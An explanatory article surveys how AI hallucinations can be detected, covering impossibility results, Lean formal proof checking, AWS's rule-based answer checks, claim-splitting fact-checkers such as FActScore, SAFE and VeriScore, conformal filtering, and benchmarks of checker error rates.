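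### What the theorem means for real checkers

In Karbasi and colleagues' game, the detector has unlimited computing power and error-free examples, and every statement is clearly true or clearly false. They argue that if detection fails even under these conditions, it should be harder in practice. These assumptions do make the game easier than the real task, but others make it harder. Outside the game, developers can train detectors on known mistakes, as with the probes in the previous section, and a checker can search for evidence about a particular claim.

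The game also requires a verdict that nobody needs. The verdict is about the whole model, and a single false statement anywhere in *G* counts as hallucination. Every current chatbot makes some false statements, so we already know the correct verdict. (Kalai and colleagues' lookup program would be an exception.) The model in the game also has no prompt, only a set of possible outputs, although the authors expect that the result would extend to prompted models.

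A fact checker has to judge individual claims, and the game's standard of success is too easy to meet for those. A detector could call every claim false until the claim appears in the stream of true statements. It would be right in the limit about any particular claim, since every true claim eventually appears and no false one does. But it would be useless in practice, because it would reject every true claim it had not yet seen, and users can't wait an unknown length of time for the final verdict.

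A checker can also be useful without being perfect. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 true ones. Of the 860 claims it passes, 5 are false, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a looser goal, in which the detector only has to establish whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

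### Why mathematics has a reliable checker

A *formal proof* spells out an argument down to the axioms and the rules of logic, so that a program can check every step. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to mathematician Thomas Hales's guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean's users have built a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

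A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, does the final checking and accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with independent software. Mathematics therefore has a separation between writing and judging that chatbots lack. A model may reach a proof by guesswork, but that does no harm as long as the kernel rejects invalid steps.

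AI has also removed much of the labour of writing formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Formalising a proof can also expose mistakes that experts overlooked. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument while formalising one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and had to take another route.

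Lean checks a proof that someone supplies, but it can't determine whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is true. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic, so even mathematics has no general truth checker. Most claims in a chatbot's answers also have no proof to check. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't follow from axioms, so a checker needs evidence from the world to verify it.

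### What "checked in Lean" leaves unchecked

Lean's kernel verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. The faulty code allows all three to be any natural number, which in Lean includes 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

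No valid proof of that version exists, so someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required *a* to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify and the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's theorem.

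Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that the system managed to prove it.

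The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report. Lean's release notes (2026) add that an independent checker did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and that someone could write a proof that exploited both. Running two checkers therefore helps less against a proof designed to fool both than against an honest mistake.

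### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large body of mathematics produced by an internal model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 372 problems among the manuscripts. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the accompanying notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

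The next day it withdrew three papers over a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena.

This is weak evidence that Lean catches errors. All three withdrawals trace back to one error, and since 55 per cent of the papers had no code, a single error was more likely than not to fall among them by chance. The way Lean's kernel works is a stronger reason to expect that it would have caught the error. The kernel rejects invalid steps, and a step that fails because of a wrong sign is invalid, so the kernel would have rejected the argument as written.

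Lean code doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked a paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that have code, around 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

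### Checking answers against formal rules

Amazon's cloud business sells a checker that applies similar methods to chatbots for companies. A customer uploads a document of rules, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into a *policy*, which is a set of logical formulas with defined variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule on parental leave:

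full-time **and** more than 12 months of service ⇒ eligible for parental leave

A user tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been with their employer for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into values for the variables: full-time is true, service is 18 months, and the claim to check is that the user is eligible. A *solver*, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true at once, then checks these values against the rule. Checking other cases against the same rule produces different verdicts.

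| User's situation | Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid | The rule implies it |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid | It contradicts the rule |
| Full-time, 8 months | Eligible | Satisfiable | It is consistent with the rule but doesn't follow from it |

The last row shows how literally the solver applies a rule. A person reading the handbook would probably take the rule to mean that *only* staff with more than 12 months of service qualify. The formula doesn't include that restriction, so the solver can't reject the answer until someone adds a rule that excludes newer staff.

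The solver's step is mathematically sound, but AWS warns that the translation "may contain errors" because language models do it. For example, if a user mentions two years of service and the variable's description doesn't say that it is measured in months, the software may fail to convert the figure to 24. To catch such errors, several models translate the text independently, and the confidence score is the proportion that agree on its meaning. As with sampled answers, if all the models misread the text in the same way, the misreading would get full confidence.

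A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy has variables for. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate, but the tool only reports its findings and doesn't block answers, so the developer has to check that list. The tool supports only US English and, like the grounding filters, assumes the customer's document is correct.

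Lean's users face the same translation problem, and researchers call it *autoformalization* in both cases. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Amazon's product as a practical version of this approach. Amazon was still working on the translation step in 2026. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a procedure that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common.

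AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which could mean that 99 per cent of correct answers pass, or that 99 per cent of the answers that pass are correct. Only the second reading would limit how many wrong answers get through, and "up to" makes 99 per cent a best case under either reading.

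### Claims with no agreed test

Formal checking works on the leave rule because "more than 12 months" has one meaning and the employer decides who qualifies. AWS tells financial firms that automated reasoning can't predict future events or handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for subjective decisions. Chatbots make claims of all three kinds, and a better solver or a larger database would not make those claims checkable.

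A checker could try to settle a vague claim, such as "Rents in Leeds are affordable", by defining "affordable" as less than 30 per cent of the median income. It would then be checking a more precise claim than the chatbot made, and a limit of 25 per cent could reverse the verdict.

Other claims are clear enough, but informed people disagree about them. Historians may read the same archives and still dispute whether a government's policy was the main cause of a famine, because they weigh the causes differently. A checker can avoid the dispute by testing whether most historians hold a certain view, but that is a claim about historians, who might be wrong. If the checker passes only majority views, it will flag a well-argued minority position as an error.

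A checker cannot verify a prediction such as "Interest rates will fall next year" when it is made, though one with current sources could catch claims that have gone out of date. Until the outcome is known, a checker can establish only whether a central bank has forecast a fall, or whether the reasons given for the prediction are accurate. If a chatbot attaches probabilities to many predictions, someone can later test whether the ones it rated at 70 per cent came true about 70 per cent of the time. This measures how well the chatbot forecasts, but the result comes too late for a user who needed to choose a mortgage.

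An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that nobody in a drug trial suffered serious side effects, but leaves out that the trial had twelve participants, all young and healthy. The sentence is true and a source supports it, so a checker that takes claims one at a time should pass it. Yet a frail 80-year-old could reasonably conclude that the drug is safe for them. Amazon's tool can catch some omissions because its policy lists in advance which conditions matter. If an answer would be right only under a condition that it doesn't mention, the developer can see from the "satisfiable" verdict that something is missing. Nobody has written such a list for an open question about a drug, and which facts the answer should include depends on who is asking and what they plan to do.

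## How do automated fact-checking systems work?

To check claims that evidence can settle, most automated systems split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and use a judge model to decide whether the evidence supports it. The best-known examples are FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). Researchers built all three to compare models by scoring large batches of answers. A checker that screened answers before users saw them could follow the same steps.

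### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a lighthouse (an invented one) and gets this reply:

> The Tarnby lighthouse opened in 1874 and replaced an older tower on Skell Point. It became automatic in 1986, which led the last keeper to leave the island. The view from the top is worth the climb.

The software first splits the reply into claims. The second sentence contains two, the date of automation and the keeper's reason for leaving. A careless split would reduce the keeper's part to "The last keeper left the island", which could be true even if automation had nothing to do with it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a real example, in which a championship win in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence of the win and evidence of the reputation don't show that one strengthened the other. Splitting too finely can inflate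 an answer's score by adding trivial claims that are easy to support. SAFE, for example, produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, including "Longwood House is a place".

Each claim then has to make sense without the rest of the answer, so "It became automatic in 1986" needs the lighthouse's name. Software that takes "it" to mean the older tower will look for evidence about the wrong building. FActScore has no step for adding this missing context. It extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty without replacing "His" with Flaherty's name.

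Next, the software removes any statement that evidence can't settle, which in this example is the remark that the view is worth the climb. A filter that is too strict also removes checkable claims, as Song and colleagues found with SAFE. If the filter is too lax, opinions stay in and the answer loses points because no web page proves them.

VeriScore uses each remaining claim as a Google query and collects up to ten results, each with a title, link and snippet. The search may miss the page that would settle the claim, or the evidence may be scattered. One claim in the VeriScore study was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era, so the claim counted as unsupported.

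A judge model then reads each claim with its search results and gives a verdict. For the lighthouse, the verdicts might look like this:

| Claim | What the results say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Tarnby lighthouse opened in 1874 | Construction began in 1874 | Supported |
| The Tarnby lighthouse replaced an older tower on Skell Point | The same | Supported |
| The Tarnby lighthouse became automatic in 1986 | The same | Supported |
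| Automation led the last keeper of the Tarnby lighthouse to leave the island | The keeper left in 1986; no reason given | Unsupported |

The judge is wrong about the opening date, probably because the building and the year both match. Its verdict on the keeper is correct because the results give no reason. The claim may still be true.

Finally, the software combines the verdicts. Three of the four claims count as supported, so the answer scores 75 per cent. This treats every claim as equally important, so in an answer about medicine, a wrong dose would lower the score by the same amount as a wrong publication date. Some systems are stricter and fail a whole sentence or answer if any claim in it fails.

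When a search doesn't support a claim, it usually leaves the claim unsettled rather than contradicting it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. They found 176 claims supported and only 9 contradicted. For 128 claims, the results left some part unsettled, and for the other 7, the results conflicted with each other. VeriScore therefore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Like the orange highlighting in Google's old double-check button, that label doesn't distinguish a false claim from one that the search couldn't settle.

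### From Wikipedia to web search

The 2023 method, FActScore, was a response to the trouble with judging whole sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three early systems for biographies of 183 people and divided the text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each. People then checked these facts against English Wikipedia. An answer's score is

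*f* = (atomic facts that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer)

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the questions it didn't decline.

The definition depends on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, whereas an answer about the causes of a war would not.

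Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, puts them in a prompt with the fact being checked and the words "True or False?", and compares the probabilities that a judge model assigns to the two answers. This is close to the P(True) method described earlier, with evidence added.

A fixed source makes results easy to reproduce, but a checker still has to look in the right part of it. One biography said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. The human checkers marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the page about *Românul* does.

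SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, so it can cover subjects that have no Wikipedia page. It kept most of FActScore's prompt for splitting text into claims, and added steps to rewrite vague references and decide whether each claim is relevant enough to check. The extra steps were slow, and processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took Song and colleagues 35 minutes.

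VeriScore differs mainly in what it extracts. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster metric based on VeriScore, FActScore and SAFE try to verify every claim in an answer, while VeriScore selects only the verifiable ones. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names in the same step. It extracted 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from GPT-4's short stories, which suggests that the filter does recognise fiction.

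Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93 per cent of their 360 judgements. But the design of the comparison favoured VeriScore. The raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the unverifiable content.

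VeriScore was expensive too. Scoring 400 GPT-4o answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, so its developers trained small open models to do the same work. Researchers still use VeriScore, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5.

### Why the score needs a length target

FActScore measures *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. With *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims,

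precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

An answer with 45 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.9, while the answer "Mary I was Queen of England" has a precision of 1. A model could therefore get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence per question and declining the hard questions, because declined questions aren't scored. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a biography of Mary I that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

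SAFE's scoring method, which VeriScore adopted, also measures *recall*. It sets a target *K* for the number of supported claims in a full answer:

recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With *K* = 64, the 50-claim answer has a recall of 45/64, or about 0.70, and a score of about 0.79. The one-sentence answer has a recall of 1/64 and a score of about 0.03.

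The target removes the reward for saying little, but it can reward guessing. As long as *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the chance that the claim is supported exceeds *S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*), half the current score. For the 50-claim answer, this threshold is about 39 per cent, so adding a claim can raise the expected score even if the claim is more likely to be unsupported than supported. Once *S* reaches *K*, the threshold rises. With 64 supported and 5 unsupported claims, another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is above about 93 per cent.

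Song and colleagues also note that the score favours long answers, even when a question needs only a short one. This matters because claims near the end of a long answer tend to be less accurate, a pattern Min and colleagues saw in all three systems they tested.

The choice of *K* can change a score considerably. In VeriScore, *K* is the median number of claims extracted from the tested models' answers to the same type of question. It ranged from 11 for requests users had sent to ChatGPT to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. With *K* = 32, the 50-claim answer would score 0.95 instead of 0.79. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which can't be higher, so two published VeriScores may not be comparable. Under either definition, adding wordier models to a test can lower the score of the same answer.

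### Splitting better, or less

Much of the recent work is about how to split sentences into claims, because the judge model can't recover what a bad split has lost. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, list the requirements for a good set of claims. Each claim should be checkable, make sense on its own and state only what the sentence implies. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence, at the level of detail the judge model handles best.

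Their splitter works through a sentence in four steps:

1. It finds the checkable part.
2. It rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone.
3. It notes relationships such as cause, comparison or order in time.
4. It extracts the claims while preserving those relationships.

The third step is meant to prevent errors like the one in the lighthouse example, where a careless split loses the link between automation and the keeper's departure.

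Magomere and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on splits written by a model about fifty times its size. They then used reinforcement learning with sentences that already had a label, *ℓ*, equal to 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The small model split a sentence, and a judge model estimated the probability that the evidence supported each piece. In one version of the training, the software combined these probabilities into their geometric mean, *p̄*, and gave the split a reward of

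1 − (*p̄* − *ℓ*)²

A single doubtful piece lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0.55. The splitter also received rewards for correct formatting and for meeting a quality checklist, which another judge model applied.

The trained splitter averaged 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's prompt, so a checker that used it would need far fewer searches. But the splitter was rewarded during training for splits that worked well with one particular judge. It may have learned to compensate for that judge's weaknesses, in which case it could do worse with a different one.

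In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that most sentences don't need splitting. Their software identifies the people, places and things in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects in a checkable way. In the lighthouse answer, it might link the lighthouse to the older tower and the tower to Skell Point. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, a judge model checks the whole sentence at once. In their test data, 88.6 per cent of the sentences in which everything was connected were within that limit.

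For a complex sentence, the judge checks each link separately but is also given the full sentence. If it can't reach a verdict on some of the links, the software rewrites them as a longer claim that includes the necessary context and searches again.

Checking a whole sentence keeps the connection between automation and the keeper's departure, but the verdict doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong. FActScore splits sentences to provide that information. A filter that only blocks or flags sentences may not need it, but a tool that corrects them does.

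### Removing claims to reach a target

*Conformal filtering* removes low-scoring claims from an answer before a user sees it, so that what remains meets a chosen reliability target. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit the approach to a 2024 paper by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They apply it to answers that a model writes after several rounds of document retrieval.

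The method starts by giving every claim a score. For a question *x*, a claim *c* and retrieved documents *d*, the score is

*R*(*c*) = max over *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)]

where "sim" is a numerical measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and negative products count as 0. A claim scores highly if it resembles a document that is also relevant to the question.

To choose a cut-off, developers need a set of calibration answers whose claims are already labelled as supported or unsupported. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims. Suppose an answer's claims score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the one at 0.5 is unsupported. The cut-off has to be just above 0.5, which also removes the supported claim at 0.3.

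The standard rule is to sort the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration answers and α is the tolerated failure rate. With 30 answers and a tolerated failure rate of 10 per cent, that is the 28th cut-off.

The rule assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration answers and the new answer are equally likely to have come in any order. The cut-off required for the new answer is then equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the 28th calibration cut-off is high enough is at least 28/31, or just over 90 per cent.

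Exchangeability fails if developers calibrate the filter on trivia questions and users then ask about tax law or last week's news. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so a filter that meets its target could still fail much more often on obscure subjects.

The target is the probability that a filtered answer contains no unsupported claims. An empty answer counts as a success, so this target has the same problem as precision. A filter can reach the target by deleting almost everything.

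Rehman and Yeh tested the method with two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of 60 questions. Without filtering, between 56 and 76 per cent of answers were fully supported. At a 95 per cent target, the figure rose to 96 or 97 per cent, but the filter kept only 4 to 31 per cent of the claims. The filter removed the most from GPT-4o-mini's answers to a set of real search queries. Fewer than 10 per cent of those answers had any text left, and only about 72 per cent of the remaining answers were fully supported.

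The small calibration set probably made the losses worse. With 30 answers and a 95 per cent target, the standard rule uses the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so the worst calibration answer determines how strictly every new answer is filtered. The scores also measure topic similarity more than truth, so a wrong date may score nearly as high as the right one. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete nearly every claim.

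The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels. Rehman and Yeh's labels came from a judge model, which was given the question, a reference answer, the retrieved evidence and the claim. If the judge wrongly accepts a claim, the calculation does not raise the cut-off to exclude it. A 95 per cent target therefore means that at least 95 per cent of filtered answers should contain no claim *that the judge would reject*. If 10 per cent of filtered answers contain a claim that the judge wrongly accepts, the true figure could be as low as 85 per cent.

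The published success rates can't reveal this kind of error because the same judge labelled the test answers. In each experiment, the judge was the model that wrote the answers.

### The FACTS suite

Large tests of factuality often avoid having to search for evidence by preparing reference material in advance. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS, a set of four such tests from Google. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced the release of 3,513 public examples. Kaggle, a platform that runs data science competitions, keeps another set private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

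| Test | Task | How judge models score it | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Short questions answered from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the answer with a reference answer | 76.4% |
| Search | Questions that often need several web searches | Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the answer with a reference answer | 83.8% |
| Multimodal | Questions about an image | A judge looks for essential facts from a list that people wrote, and for contradictions | 46.9% |
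| Grounding | Long answers based on a supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the whole answer is grounded | 74.2% |

Preparing the references takes a lot of human work. For the Parametric test, three people checked each question and answer and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. A live chatbot can't use this approach, because nobody has written a reference answer to the question a user types. The Grounding judges work without a reference answer, but they need a document to check the response against, as do the commercial filters described earlier.

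An answer also fails the Grounding test if a judge finds that it doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports every word. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the model replies only, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." That answer would get a full score on FActScore if the company's report supported it.

Using Gemini models as judges could favour Google's own models, since judge models tend to rate their own output higher. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies for the Grounding test. For the Parametric test, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge with a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. Bias is also less likely on the Parametric test because the judge only checks a short answer against a reference.

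The overall FACTS score is the average of the four tests. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. By 25 March 2026, the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 67.7 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI tests. That is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's earlier score, so Kaggle had presumably removed or rescored that model. The March figures are more than eight months old, so they are of little use for judging today's best models.

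The newer leader scored 85.6 per cent on Search and 78.9 per cent on Parametric, both higher than Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Its average was lower, so its Grounding and Multimodal scores must have been worse by a combined total of about nine points. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on the image questions with 46.9 per cent, the same score as in December.

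## How often do automated checkers get it wrong?

A checker can pass a claim that the evidence doesn't support, or flag one that the evidence does support. Two rates measure these mistakes:

false support rate = unsupported claims passed as supported / all unsupported claims

false alarm rate = supported claims flagged as unsupported / all supported claims

In a 2026 comparison using answers that people had labelled, the best checker missed 36 per cent of the claims it was supposed to catch, a measure called the false support rate. Stricter checkers miss fewer, but they can wrongly flag a third of the good claims.

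### A test on answers labelled by people

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built EAVer, a checker that avoids searching separately for every claim. It lists the claims in an answer, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups them by subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches the web, briefly summarizes the results and uses the summary to judge the whole group.

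To train the checker, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of answers with the correct label for each claim. Claude then wrote investigations that reached those labels through actual searches. The researchers trained small open models on the 1,447 investigations that passed automatic quality checks. The best version uses Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

The first test set has 22,532 claims from the collection that also supplied the training answers. The second has 6,954 claims from a benchmark that Wan, Tan and colleagues built from 400 long answers (*FaStfact*, 2025). The second set is the better test because people labelled its claims and EAVer had not trained on any of them.

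| Checker | Searches per answer | False support rate, first set | False support rate, human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | none | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | none | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | none | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | none | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
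| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |

SAFE, running on GPT-4.1 and making about 107 searches per answer, passed 66 per cent of the unsupported claims in the human-labelled set, while GPT-4.1 without searches passed 61 per cent. Searching did help on the first set, but SAFE still passed nearly two-thirds of the unsupported claims there. Zheng and colleagues argue that untrained models tend to accept whatever they are asked to check, and that access to a search engine doesn't teach them when to question a plausible claim. Their training, which also taught the model to search, cut the share of unsupported claims that Qwen3-8B passed in the human-labelled set from 90 to 36 per cent.

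The table doesn't include a frontier model with its own search, the checker a company like Anthropic or OpenAI would be most likely to use. Claude Opus 4.8 came within about six points of EAVer from memory alone, so it might well have beaten it with search, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The 36 per cent is therefore the best result in this test, but probably not the best anyone could achieve in late 2026.

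The rates also leave out some errors. To score a checker, the researchers matched its list of claims to the human list by similarity of wording, and counted only the verdicts on matched claims. A false claim that the checker never extracts reaches the user without a warning but doesn't count as a miss. EAVer and VeriFastScore are therefore less evenly matched than their tie suggests. Another score combines the share of human-listed claims a checker found with the share of its own claims that had a match. On the human-labelled set, EAVer got 74 out of 100 and VeriFastScore got 46. Some of that gap may come from differences in how finely the checkers split text into claims, rather than from missed claims.

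Zheng and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but their overall accuracy score allows a rough estimate because it depends on both kinds of mistake. If 10 to 30 per cent of the claims in the human-labelled set were unsupported, EAVer's false alarm rate was roughly 8 to 16 per cent.

Wan and colleagues had already found that older checkers scored answers too high. Using a formula like VeriScore's, they calculated an average score of 0.79 from human labels, compared with 0.90 from VeriScore and 0.96 from SAFE. This was partly because the checkers split answers into claims badly. In one 19-sentence answer, 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted were faulty, for example because they repeated another claim or were tautologies.

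The automated checker FaStfact gave an overall score of 0.78, almost the same as the human labels, but this is partly because its errors cancelled out. It gave biographies 0.68, compared with 0.52 from the human labels, and another set of questions 0.77, compared with 0.89. A developer who used it to compare models on a mixed set of questions might get reasonable results, but a reader checking one biography would get a score that was much too high.

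### What a check costs

A service that checked a million answers a day would need about 107 million searches with SAFE and about 3 million with EAVer. For a single relevant claim, SAFE can make up to eight calls to a language model as well as five searches. Wan and colleagues measured average token use of 49,622 for SAFE, 22,848 for VeriScore and 5,615 for FaStfact.

FaStfact and EAVer both save money by judging some claims from memory. This shortcut did no visible harm in the EAVer study, even though a model that has learned a myth will confidently approve it. When the researchers removed the step that let confident groups skip the search, the number of searches nearly doubled, but the false support rate stayed at 36 per cent.

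Confidence was still a poor guide to where the mistakes were. EAVer correctly judged 85 per cent of its high-confidence claims, 67 per cent of the medium ones and 80 per cent of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar, so the model searches too broadly. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, and a page that mentions both years is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain a rare name or technical term, which makes the search more precise.

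### Reading the cited source

SAFE and VeriScore read only the snippets that a search engine returns, but the sentence that settles a claim may be deep inside a PDF. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a judge that opens the cited pages and documents, and used it to measure how often chatbots make unsupported claims. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. To limit the cost, they tested the chatbots on 500 of these, using all the coding questions and 100 from each of the other fields. They told the chatbots to cite a source for their factual claims, and had a language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions in each conversation.

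For everything except coding, the judge checks that each claim's cited source exists and matches the details in the citation, and that its text supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a chatbot correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the reference exists would have missed this error.

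Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60 per cent without web search and 30 per cent with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 54 and 38 per cent. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

Search reduced bad references proportionally more than unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's share of bad references from 39 to 7 per cent, and its share of claims that the cited source didn't support from 84 to 30 per cent. The second figure apparently includes the first, because the judge is told to fail a legal claim's content whenever its reference fails, and the instructions for other fields are similar. If so, about three-quarters of the failures with search cited a real source that didn't support the claim.

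The 30 per cent is not a rate of false statements, because the judge also fails claims that their sources support only in part. It rejected one reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. But when the judge can't open a source, it counts the claim as not hallucinated. For coding, the figure is the share of answers with at least one invented package, command or function, so the overall average mixes rates per claim with rates per answer.

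Newer models still make unsupported claims even when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the latest models from four leading American developers had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent.

Reading full sources was affordable. Fan and colleagues spent about 11 cents on searches for ten answers. Including the judge model, GPT-5-mini, the total cost was about a third of that of an OpenAI model with web search in the same role. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check ten answers by hand.

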